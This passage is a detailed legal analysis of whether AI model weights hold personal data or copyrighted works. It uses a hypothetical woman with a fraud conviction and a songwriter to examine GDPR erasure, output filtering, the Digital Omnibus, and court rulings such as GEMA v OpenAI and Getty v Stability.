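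A filter has the most effect for a customer that buys access to the model, acts on its own account and handles only prompts and answers, never the model file. If the filter reliably keeps the woman out of the answers, that customer may hold no data about her from the model. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), a Swiss law firm's analysis, would extend this reasoning to the model itself, judging whether it contains personal data from the perspective of the people who write the input and can see the output. A filter could have much more effect under that approach, but the approach is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's insistence on direct access. A cloud company that stores the weights on the developer's behalf also cannot rely on its own ignorance, because the draft guidelines assess such a company from the developer's perspective.

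### California's wording

AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to the California Consumer Privacy Act that took effect in January 2025, provides that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed files, encrypted files and AI systems that are capable of outputting personal information. Under this wording, whether a model contains personal information depends in practice on what it can output, so nobody has to settle what weights are or decide whether a fragment like "ller" relates to a person.

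That may give filters more legal weight in California than in Europe. The statute refers to AI systems, and a system normally includes the software around the model. A company could argue that a system is not capable of outputting the woman's details if its filter dependably blocks them. The opposing argument is that the model inside the system is still capable of outputting them. The statute's text does not clearly settle the matter.

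The woman would probably lose in California for a different reason. The Act excludes publicly available information, including what a business reasonably believes came lawfully from widely distributed media. Its right to deletion also covers information that a business collected from the consumer. The information in three local news reports is therefore unlikely to qualify for deletion, whereas a user's own chats with the company could. California's law is explicit that personal information may be inside an AI system, but the law protects less of that information.

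Before the governor signed the bill, Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (August 2024) called the Hamburg finding controversial and warned that the US and EU approaches could diverge. The EDPB's December 2024 opinion brought them closer.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. The amended Article 4(1) would have said that information is not necessarily personal data for one organisation merely because another can identify the person. It would also have said that information does not become personal for the organisation that holds it now because a likely later recipient can identify the person, which is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's rule on passing data on. These changes would have made it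 much easier for a firm that held a model's weights but lacked the means to extract anything from them to argue that the weights were anonymous, though they would have done little for a developer with the training set and skilled engineers.

In February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS objected to the revised definition of personal data. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes them as saying that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". The member states also opposed the revision and dropped it from their compromise text.

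They replaced it with a new Article 29a. According to an explanatory paper from the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, the article would move parts of the GDPR's introductory recitals into the binding text, including the reference to means reasonably likely to be used. It would also require the EDPB to issue an opinion on criteria for pseudonymisation and anonymisation. By June, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the negotiators had added a paragraph on passing coded data to someone who can identify the people in it. Critics who wanted a narrower definition were unhappy, and Truth on the Market complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the Council was giving more interpretive power to the regulators whose broad readings had made reform necessary.

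The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White confirms in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it keeps the existing definition of personal data. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position, Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and Parliament expects to agree its own in February 2027. The two institutions can't negotiate a final text until then, so they will miss the end-of-2026 deadline set by the EU's heads of government. The Commission's version of the definition could still return in those talks, though the member states have resisted it since February 2026.

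## What erasure requests and withdrawn consent require under the GDPR

Suppose the woman with the fraud conviction writes to the company behind the chatbot and asks it to erase everything it holds about her. Her request includes her name, links to the three news reports and a copy of the chatbot's answer about her. The company has to work out whether she has a ground for erasure, whether an exception applies, and whether it can find her data. Her request covers the model's weights only if they count as personal data.

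### Grounds for erasure

Article 17(1) of the GDPR obliges a controller to erase personal data without undue delay if any one of six grounds applies:

- (a) the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for;
- (b) the person has withdrawn consent, and no other legal ground covers the processing;
- (c) the person has objected, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue;
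- (d) the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- (e) another law requires erasure;
- (f) an online service collected the data from a child.

The woman never consented and wasn't a child, and no other law requires the company to delete news reports. Ground (a) rarely helps either, because a developer that keeps training new models can argue that it still needs its training set. The remaining grounds for erasure are objection and unlawful processing.

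Article 21 lets her object if the company relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that does not need consent. To use this basis, the company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and not override the interests of the people concerned. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft that the Board put out for consultation in July, treat legitimate interests as the usual basis for training on scraped data.

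She must base her objection on her particular situation, for instance that she has rebuilt her life since the conviction. The company must then stop processing her data unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests. It will struggle to do so for the training files, because a model can be trained without those three pages. The company's main obstacle is the cost of removing the information from the weights, but that cost is not a reason for wanting the data, and it is unclear whether it could count as a compelling ground.

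She may have a stronger argument that the processing was unlawful. Article 10 allows processing of data about criminal convictions only under the control of official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards. Newspapers can usually rely on national exemptions for journalism, but a chatbot company probably can't. If no law authorised the company to train on the conviction, ground (d) applies without weighing of interests.

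The company could best reply by citing *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019). The Court of Justice refused to exempt search engines from the rules on criminal convictions and sensitive data, but held that the rules bind a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine therefore has to check a link when somebody asks for its removal, but does not have to vet the whole web in advance. If courts extended this reasoning to AI developers, the company might not have breached the rules by collecting the three pages unknowingly, but it could no longer plead ignorance once it had read her letter.

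### Exceptions to erasure

Article 17(3) lets the controller keep the data to the extent necessary for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, certain research and archiving, or legal claims.

The company will probably invoke freedom of information, and the leading case on it is *Google Spain* (C-131/12, 2014). In 1998, a Spanish newspaper published notices about an auction of a man's property to recover his social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. The Court held that Google had to remove the links from the results for his name, even though the newspaper could lawfully leave the notices online. A person's rights generally override the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information through a name search, unless the public has a particular reason for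 access, such as the person's role in public life. This test would favor a private woman with an old conviction over a finance minister with the same conviction.

Even where a search engine may keep links to reports of criminal proceedings, *GC and Others* also requires it to arrange the results so that they reflect the person's current legal position. If an appeal court had quashed the woman's conviction, a report of the appeal would have to come first. A chatbot gives a single answer, so the equivalent might be to start with the acquittal.

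The research exception could help a public project such as Apertus more than a commercial developer. It applies only if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting three pages from a file would not meet that test, but having to retrain the model might.

The exception for legal claims can bring one person's rights into conflict with another's. If the songwriter sues the company for copying the lyric, the training set is evidence, and the company may have to preserve it. It could then keep the three news pages for the lawsuit but couldn't use them to train the next model.

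### Finding the woman in the model

Under Article 12, the company has one month to tell the woman what it has done about her request. It can take two more months if the request is complex or it has received many, but it must explain the delay within the first month. If it refuses, it has to give its reasons within the month and tell her that she can complain to a regulator or go to court. It can't charge her unless her request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The company can delete three pages from a set of files in this time, but it may not be able to retrain a large model, and it could hardly do so for every request.

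The company also has to find her data. Under Article 11, a controller need not keep or acquire extra information solely to identify people in order to comply with the GDPR. If the company shows that it can't identify her, the rights in Articles 15 to 20, which include access, rectification and erasure, do not apply unless she supplies information that makes identification possible. The links in her letter make it possible to identify her in the training files.

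*Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the obstacles to correcting and erasing personal data in models, reports that the CNIL, France's data protection authority, requires a controller to check the model itself and not rely only on the training set. This makes sense because most training text leaves no recoverable wording in the weights. But the CNIL's guidance accepts that, with current techniques, controllers usually cannot identify an individual inside a model. Under Article 12(2), a company that demonstrates this may refuse a person's erasure request.

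Grasshoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of this guidance could become a dangerous loophole. The company would have trouble using it in the woman's case, because she has sent an answer in which the chatbot names her and describes her conviction. If the model still gives that answer with retrieval switched off, the company has found her, or at least confirmed that the model produces data about her. The company could also compare the probability of "fraud" after her name with the probability after similar names, as Staufer did. If these tests find nothing, the company has a better case for refusal, although the model could still contain the information.

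A more common kind of audit would not help her. The developer adds made-up records, called "canaries", to the training data and later tests whether the model leaks them. This measures how much the model leaks in general, but not whether it has memorised three particular pages. Only the original developer can run such an audit, because the canaries must be added before training.

A serious argument against requiring companies to search their models is that probing for one person's data can expose other people's. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest that forcing a company without the training data to do this may conflict with the purpose of Article 11. The article's text only removes the obligation to process extra information to identify someone, and they overstate it by describing it as a prohibition. A company may still choose to test its model.

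Article 11 also leaves the right to object in place, because its exemption covers only Articles 15 to 20 and the right to object is in Article 21. A company that can't find the woman's data in its model therefore still has to deal with her objection, though it is hard to see how it would stop processing data it can't locate.

### Recipients and downloaded weights

If the company erases her data, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It must also name those recipients if she asks. If the company made the data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that she wants copies erased, but it does not have to make them comply.

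What the company must do depends on how it distributes its model. If outsiders can use the model only through the company's servers, the company has only one copy to update. If it licenses the weights to a few customers, Article 19 applies. According to Grasshoff and colleagues, the CNIL then expects the company to send those customers an updated version and, where necessary, require them by contract to use it.

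Openly released models are the hardest case. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, and nobody has a complete list of those who did. Reasonable steps may then amount to little more than publishing a notice and a new version of the model. Apertus's developers plan to publish an output filter, which would be such a step, but it would not change the weights people have already downloaded.

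An updated version can also create a new privacy problem. Grasshoff and colleagues cite attacks that recovered deleted training data by comparing a model's old and new weights. If the model is open, anyone who kept the old weights can make this comparison, and these are the people the developer most needs to reach. A notice that named the woman would make her data easier to recover.

People who download models also modify them and publish the results. Grasshoff and colleagues call these derivatives "models in the dark", because each organisation usually knows only the ones directly before and after it in the chain. Suppose a small firm builds a chatbot on a modified Llama model, and the woman complains to the firm. The firm has no training files and may never have heard of the news reports. It can filter its own product, but the data remain in the model it started from and in every other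 model built on that one. If she writes to the original developer instead, the small firm's copy will not change even if the developer completely retrains its own model.

### When the model says something false

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. The accuracy principle in Article 5 separately requires controllers to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve.

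The Austrian privacy group noyb has used these rules in two complaints against OpenAI. It filed the first with Austria's data protection authority in April 2024, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a man with no criminal record. ChatGPT had told him that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons, and mixed this with correct details such as his home town. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model so that it would stop producing such results.

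Neither complaint seems to have led to a published decision on what correction requires. OpenAI's European base is in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) would normally lead on GDPR complaints about ChatGPT.

An editor can find and correct a wrong date of birth in a newspaper archive. The wrong date that ChatGPT gave may never have appeared in its training data. The model may have generated it because the right date was rare in that data or absent from it. The same is probably true of the murders, which the model seems to have generated around real details. If these false statements were never in the training data, deleting data from it can't remove them.

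The EDPB avoids this difficulty by applying the accuracy principle to outputs as well. Under its draft scraping guidelines, if a developer expects a model to output personal data, the output should comply with the principle, and the developer should consider the final result of training to minimise errors. A company can reply that accuracy depends on purpose, and that it does not promise users a reliable biography when its chatbot warns them about mistakes. That defence is reasonable for a poem about a footballer but much weaker for a factual answer about who someone is.

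Suppression works better for false statements than for true ones, since blocking a false claim that someone committed murder stops most of the harm and may leave nothing false stored in the weights. But a filter can't correct an error by supplying the right date, which is what the Austrian complainant wanted from ChatGPT. A retrieval index can, if the software fetches a reliable page and the model follows it. In the Norwegian case, noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT had begun to search the web for information about people and no longer called the man a murderer, but objected that the false information might still be inside the model.

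### Withdrawn consent

Most people whose data are in a training set never consented to training. In its draft, the EDPB considers consent an unlikely legal basis for scraping, because a developer has no relationship with the millions of people whose data it collects. Posting something publicly doesn't amount to consent, and neither does a website's lack of a robots.txt file, which specifies what crawlers may collect.

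Consent matters more when the developer deals with people directly. A company may ask users whether it can use their conversations to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. A clinic may ask patients for explicit consent to use their records, because Article 9 prohibits processing health data without an exception such as explicit consent. Voice recordings are another likely case. In one of the EDPB's examples, an organisation builds a voice generator from publicly available recordings and takes no steps to protect them or limit misuse. It cannot rely on legitimate interests, so it would need to add safeguards or find another legal basis, such as the speakers' consent.

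Under Article 7(3), a person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. If a company trained on a user's conversations in April with her consent and she withdrew it in June, the April training remains lawful. The company must stop using the conversations for training, and Article 17(1)(b) requires it to erase them unless another legal ground applies.

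It is less clear whether the company may keep running the model it trained in April. The GDPR defines processing to include storage and use. If the weights contain the user's personal data, the company is still processing those data after she withdraws consent, whenever it stores the model or uses it to answer a question about her. On this reading, Article 7(3) protects the training run but not the continued use of the model. This argument rests on the GDPR's definitions. The EDPB has not yet endorsed it, and the Board's draft does not address withdrawal.

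If the model is anonymous, however, the GDPR does not apply to it, and the company can keep it even though her conversations helped improve it. They may have made the model slightly better at explaining tax forms, but that skill is not information about her. The GDPR would then require less than exact unlearning, which would also remove that improvement, and probably less than she wanted when she withdrew her consent.

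An actor who consented to a synthetic copy of her voice is in a stronger position. The EDPB has said that a model designed to mimic one person cannot be anonymous. A filter would be useless because every output imitates her. If she withdraws consent and the company has no other legal ground, deleting the model looks like the only way to comply. But the company may have relied on a contract with her instead of consent, in which case she has no consent to withdraw.

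Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent, a company cannot switch to legitimate interests when someone withdraws consent, because it must choose its legal basis before it collects the data and tell people what it is. Medical researchers may have a stronger case for keeping the data, since the research exception to erasure can apply even after a patient withdraws consent. They would still have to show that erasure would seriously impair the research.

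### Objecting before and after training

When a person objects before training, the developer only needs to leave that person's posts out of the training files, and the model never learns from them. In spring 2025, for example, Meta told its European users that it would train AI on their public posts and gave them a form to object before it started. Users who objected later could still keep their posts out of future training.

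The EDPB's draft encourages developers to offer more than Article 21 requires. It suggests a "discretionary and prior right to object", which appears to mean that people could object in advance without giving a reason. It also suggests an opt-out list, where people could identify themselves on particular websites before scraping begins. A developer that offers these options improves its case for relying on legitimate interests.

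They would help a social media user more than the woman. She doesn't know which companies are about to scrape the three newspapers, and only the newspapers can add a robots.txt file to their websites. If they do, the EDPB expects developers to leave those sites out, but a newspaper may be willing to let crawlers read its archive.

After training, a successful objection leads to erasure under ground (c). The company can delete the files as easily as before, but the EDPB acknowledges that, with current technology, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model". It lists this among the consequences for individuals, which the developer weighs against its own interests. The difficulty of removal is therefore a reason for more care before training. If regulators also accept it as a reason to refuse erasure afterwards, developers will benefit from a problem that should have made them more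 careful.

An objection made after a model has been trained still has some value, because companies keep releasing new models. It can keep the person's data out of the next training run if the developer removes the data from its files and does not collect them again. The objection helps much less if the developer builds the new model from the previous one's weights, since the old data may carry over.

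### Whether suppression is enough

The case for suppression begins with *Google Spain*, where the remedy was a form of suppression. Google had to stop listing the auction notices in searches for the man's name, but the notices stayed online and Google could still list them for other searches. The Court decided the case under the GDPR's predecessor, which gave people a right to "rectification, erasure or blocking". Article 17 of the GDPR does not mention blocking, but in its 2019 delisting cases the Court treated delisting as a remedy under that article too. A controller can therefore sometimes satisfy Article 17 without destroying every copy of the data.

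The EDPB's draft also accepts filters in one limited setting. It adapts *GC and Others* to special categories of data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, that a developer scrapes unintentionally despite trying to avoid them. Its demands vary with the stage of development:

| Stage | What the EDPB expects |
|---|---|
| Before collection | precise criteria and filters to keep sensitive data out |
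| After collection | deletion from the dataset as soon as the developer identifies the data, including after a plausible request |
| During development | resistance to extraction, testing and output filters |
| After development | constant monitoring and stronger filters if sensitive data appear; unlearning in the longer term |

The draft adds that unlearning may become an alternative to filters or retraining if algorithms can one day guarantee deletion. This concession to developers allows some sensitive data to stay in the weights for now, but it is not a general rule about erasure requests. The developer has to show that its processing resembles a search engine's, that it collected the sensitive data only incidentally, and that it couldn't reliably detect that data in advance. The concession may not cover the woman, because a conviction falls under Article 10 and the EDPB's list concerns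 the special categories in Article 9. The Court's judgment dealt with both articles, so the company could argue for the same treatment here.

Privacy World, a blog by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, rejects the comparison with search engines. It argues that the Court gave search engines some flexibility because they can always undo the harm to an individual by removing a link, and anyone can check that the link is gone. A developer can't remove one person's data from a trained model's weights and can only filter the model's outputs.

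This objection is partly right, but it overstates how much search engines erase, since Google does not have to purge a delisted page from its index. The more important difference is that delisting is more reliable than filtering a model's output. Delisting removes a known link from the results for a known name, so a failure is easy to spot. A chatbot user, by contrast, can ask about a person without naming her, for example as "the treasurer who went to prison", and the model can phrase its answer in many ways. The weights may also leave the company's control through a release or a leak, in which case the filter no longer protects her.

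Filters can reduce the interference with people's rights, although Privacy World also claims that they do not reduce it at all because the data remain in the model. In *Google Spain*, the Court was especially concerned that a name search lets anybody easily assemble a profile of a person. A filter that keeps the woman's neighbours from learning about her conviction reduces that harm considerably, even though the company still holds the data.

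The GDPR's wording supports a better argument against suppression. Article 18 separately provides for "restriction of processing", which lets a controller keep data but no longer use it freely. A person can ask for restriction instead of erasure when the processing is unlawful. A company that leaves the woman's conviction in the weights and blocks the answers has done something much closer to restriction. If that always counted as erasure, the choice between the two would mean little.

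The GDPR does not define erasure. In 2018 Austria's data protection authority accepted that a company can erase personal data by anonymizing them rather than physically destroying them. An output filter would not make the data anonymous to the developer, who can run the same weights without it.

There is also disagreement over whether a person can demand retraining despite its cost. Grasshoff and colleagues quote Juliussen, Rui and Johansen, who argued in 2023 that a person can demand full retraining under Article 17 because only full retraining comes with a proven guarantee. The CNIL, however, describes retraining as very expensive in its guidance and concludes that "the request for erasure may in principle be rejected". The GDPR's recitals also recognise controllers' freedom to conduct a business alongside data protection.

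The text of Article 17 supports Juliussen and colleagues. It mentions cost in Article 17(2), which covers informing others about data made public, but not in Article 17(1), which sets out the basic duty to erase. The CNIL's approach is easier to apply, because few regulators would make a company repeat months of training over three news pages. But it makes a person's rights depend on the size of the model. A clinic that fine-tuned a small model could probably afford to repeat the fine-tuning, while the developer of a very large model could refuse to retrain it.

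Even the CNIL treats filters as a fallback for cases where other measures prove disproportionate, according to Grasshoff and colleagues, and not as equivalent to erasure. In the woman's case, the company should probably delete the three pages from its training files and retrieval index, and it may also have to filter the chatbot's answers. If it can show that removing the data from the weights would be disproportionate, a regulator that follows the CNIL may let it leave the weights unchanged.

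Ireland's Data Protection Commission matters at least as much in practice, because it leads the supervision of many of the largest technology companies. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews the Commission's supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. It describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which officials try to influence a product before the company starts processing personal data. The CNIL's guidance, by contrast, deals with individual requests about models that already exist. Early engagement is better suited to a technology that makes deletion so difficult, because it can keep data out of the weights. But the process involves only the regulator and the company, not the woman, and it can't help her once the model has been trained on the news reports.

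### Changes that are not yet law

The EDPB may still revise the guidelines. The consultation ran until 30 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*), and no final version seems to have followed yet.

The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, could change the law. The proposal included a new Article 88c, which would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. In return, according to a position statement by EAIF (2026), people would get a right to object that the company could not override. The woman would then not need to explain her situation, and the company could not cite compelling grounds to refuse her objection.

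In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor considered the proposed new basis unnecessary and wanted a clearer right to object if it stayed, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states had rejected Article 88c. However, their October position contains a similar provision, Article 88bis.

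The October version appears to drop the stronger right to object. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that it applies the ordinary right in Article 21 to all AI processing, whatever the legal basis. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this an empty safeguard because Article 21 would apply anyway. That is true for a company that relies on legitimate interests, as most developers do. If KIberblick is right about the wording, the change would matter mainly for processing on another basis, such as a contract, where people currently have no general right to object. The woman would be no better off than she is now, and she might find it harder to learn what the company holds, because the member states also want to make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests.

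Their position goes further for sensitive data that end up in a training set by accident. A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The Commission had proposed a looser condition that, according to a European Parliament summary, covers cases where removal is disproportionate.

Either version would make output suppression an explicit legal substitute for removal, though only for this kind of data. The duty to keep the data from third parties would be hard to reconcile with letting anyone download the model's weights. The proposal is also oddly uneven, since it offers a fallback for a stray medical diagnosis but leaves Article 17 unchanged for an ordinary date of birth. Developers will probably argue that a filter good enough for the diagnosis must also be enough for the date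 of birth.

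## Whether copyright law treats the model as a copy

Suppose the chatbot prints the songwriter's full lyric when a user asks for it. If only that answer infringes copyright, the company can stop the infringement with a filter that reliably blocks the lyric, although it may still owe damages for past answers. But if the weights are a reproduction of the lyric, the filter leaves an infringing copy on the company's servers, and the songwriter can object to the model even if it never outputs the lyric again.

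The training files are a separate matter from the model. The company had to copy the lyric from the web before training on it, and nobody disputes that this made ordinary copies. The dispute is over whether an exception allowed them.

Lemley and Cooper note that courts and litigants paid little attention to the status of the weights until November 2025. That month, courts in London and Munich ruled on it a week apart and reached opposite results.

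### Nine lyrics in Munich

GEMA, the German collecting society for music, has more than 100,000 composers, songwriters and publishers as members, according to RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*. In November 2024 it sued two OpenAI companies over nine German lyrics, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the case covered only OpenAI's models 4 and 4o, and that both sides agreed OpenAI had trained on the lyrics.

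GEMA's evidence was that anyone could get the lyrics by asking ChatGPT for the text or the refrain of a named song. The Munich Regional Court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a lyric has 200 tokens, and a model that had never seen it would give each correct token a probability of one in eight. The chance of producing the lyric by luck would be

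$$(1/8)^{200} \approx 10^{-181}.$$

A model that had memorised the lyric and gave each token a probability of 0.99 would print it about 13% of the time.

OpenAI argued that its models reflect what they learned from the whole training set and do not store particular texts, and that GEMA had to point to specific, definable data in the model. The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments on 11 November 2025. EU law gives authors control over direct or indirect reproduction "by any means and in any form", and the court held that a set of probabilities can be such a form if the work can be made perceptible again with technical help. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the judges relied on computer science research showing that training data can become embedded in weights and remain retrievable. OpenAI also blamed the users who typed the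 prompts, but the court held OpenAI responsible because it had chosen the training data and built the models, and the prompts were simple.

OpenAI's other defence was the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The exception lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis and keep the copy for as long as is necessary for that analysis. Rightholders can opt out, but for works online they must do so in an appropriate way, such as a machine-readable notice. The exception covers copying but not communication to the public, so it offers little defence when a chatbot shows the lyric to users.

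The judges accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes to assemble a training set, because those copies serve the analysis. They held that it does not cover a lyric that stays in the finished weights, because that lyric serves no further analysis. On this reasoning, the songwriter could object to a memorised lyric without having opted out. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that tracks media law, reports that the court considered the point too clear to refer to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

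The court largely granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) adds that the court dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. If the ruling stands, filtering out the infringing answers would not end the infringement in the weights.

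### Whether being able to produce a text means storing it

Critics of the judgment object that the court mistook reproducibility for storage. A model that can produce a lyric, they argue, need not contain one, because the text comes into existence only when someone prompts the model. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, describes memorisation as a "probabilistic, non-perceptible encoding" and questions whether it should count as reproduction. On the blog TechnoLlama, in *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, the law scholar Andres Guadamuz similarly objects to treating statistical patterns in weights as copies. (Guadamuz has also co-written a Google-funded study of a case in which Google is the defendant.)

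*Copyright in Formaldehyde*, an essay on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, makes the objection more precise by dividing training into at least five stages. Collecting and cleaning text leaves ordinary copies on disks. The training loop mostly makes copies in a computer's memory that the software soon overwrites. Saying that "training" copies a lyric therefore leaves it unclear where the copy is, and a copy made at the first stage does not prove that the finished model contains one.

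This is a fair warning about careless language, but it does little to explain GEMA's evidence. A piano can play a song without containing it because the pianist supplies the tune, whereas a user who types a song title into ChatGPT supplies almost none of the words. If the chatbot answers without searching the web, the rest of the lyric has to come from the weights.

*The Files are in the Computer* (2025), by Cooper and James Grimmelmann, defines a model as having memorised a work if someone can reconstruct from it, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that work. A video recorder copies any film equally well, but a model reproduces some texts far more readily than others because of its training. The paper concludes that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it in the legal sense.

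The critics' objection is stronger for texts that are harder to extract. A language model gives some probability to almost any sequence of words. If even a tiny chance of producing a text counted as storing it, every model would contain almost every possible lyric, including those not yet written. The law therefore needs a threshold for how likely the output must be. The Munich judges did not have to set one because the model produced the nine lyrics in their case in response to simple questions.

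### GEMA's second case, against Suno

On 31 July 2026 the same chamber of the Munich court applied its reasoning to music. Suno, an American company, runs a generator that turns short text prompts into songs. It had trained its models in the United States on millions of recordings copied from YouTube by bypassing the site's download protection. According to Conventus Law, the case covered six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". This time GEMA did not sue over the lyrics.

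The orders do more than ban certain outputs. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* reports that Suno must stop copying the six works for training in the United States, stop storing them "as parameters or other data structures" inside the model, and stop offering that model in Germany. Suno can be fined up to €250,000 for each breach.

A filter could not satisfy the order about parameters, because Suno would need a model that no longer contains the six works. Under the judgment, the order does not depend on whether there is a practical way to remove them. Suno could instead withdraw the model from Germany, but that would not address the order about training in the United States.

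Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls the decision the first European ruling that training wholly outside the EU can lead to liability under German copyright law. The court applied American law to the training and found that fair use, a flexible exception for some unlicensed uses, did not protect a generator whose outputs reproduced the copyrighted works.

Most songwriters could not simply copy GEMA's strategy. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* explains that only collecting societies can bring claims over acts in the United States before the Munich court in this way, and only if those claims are linked to a German case. An individual songwriter could rely on the finding that the model itself infringes German law, but that finding concerned models on German servers, so a company might avoid it by moving the weights abroad. A higher court could also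 disagree, because this is a first-instance judgment.

### Getty's photographs in London

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. During the trial, Getty withdrew its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. Suppression had dealt with the outputs Getty complained of, but Getty kept its claim about the model itself.

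Getty's remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which concerns dealing in infringing copies that someone else may have made. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Getty had to show that someone had imported Stable Diffusion into the UK or dealt in it there, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or had reason to believe this.

On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing, such as software on a remote server, can be an article. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because its weights are not a copy of Getty's photographs and do not store one. She described the weights as the product of "patterns and features" learned during training.

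In December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty wants the term to cover a model even if it contains no copy of a photograph. The Court of Appeal does not seem to have ruled yet. Taylor Wessing (2026) suggests that the court could reach the same result as Smith for different reasons.

A win for Getty might have limited practical effect. Taylor Wessing notes that the weights enter the UK only when someone downloads the model. The web version uses weights kept on servers abroad, so it would presumably not infringe, and Stability could use it to avoid the ruling. If a company kept its weights outside the UK and filtered the answers it sent to British users, the songwriter would struggle to object to either the model or its outputs in the UK.

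### Why Munich and London differ

The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest, because the claimants argued different things. GEMA argued that the lyrics were in the model. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion counted as an infringing copy because making its weights would have infringed copyright if the training had taken place in the UK. As Faegre Drinker (2025) explain, Getty did not argue that the model was a copy of its photographs or stored any. Smith therefore had no reason to weigh evidence of memorisation like GEMA's.

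The evidence also differed, since a model is more likely to memorise a much-reprinted lyric than a stock photograph that appears once or twice in its training set. Stable Diffusion does memorise some pictures. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues searched among the 350,000 most duplicated training images and extracted about a hundred near-copies from an early version of the model. Smith's finding that the model stored none of Getty's works is compatible with this, but it does not mean that image models never store anything.

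The two courts differed partly because they applied different legal texts. The Munich judges applied the EU's broad right of reproduction, while Smith interpreted a rule about articles that someone imports or sells. But British law also has a broad right, since it defines copying to include storing a work in any medium by electronic means. A songwriter who could get a whole lyric out of a model with one question would have a much better case in London than Getty had, though she would still have to connect the copy to the UK.

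### The first case at the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice could eventually settle the question for the whole EU, but its first case on generative AI may not. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of articles from its news sites. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explains that the claim rests on a special right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles.

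Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026. He recommends that the Court decline to answer the questions about training, which he considers hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of those articles. For completeness, he adds that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works.

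Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, sets out two limits on that view. The developer needs lawful access, so it may not use obvious pirate sites or bypass technical protection. It must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as an opt-out, and even a reservation in a site's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. The songwriter may struggle to use either method because she does not control the lyric sites, forums and blogs that reprint her words.

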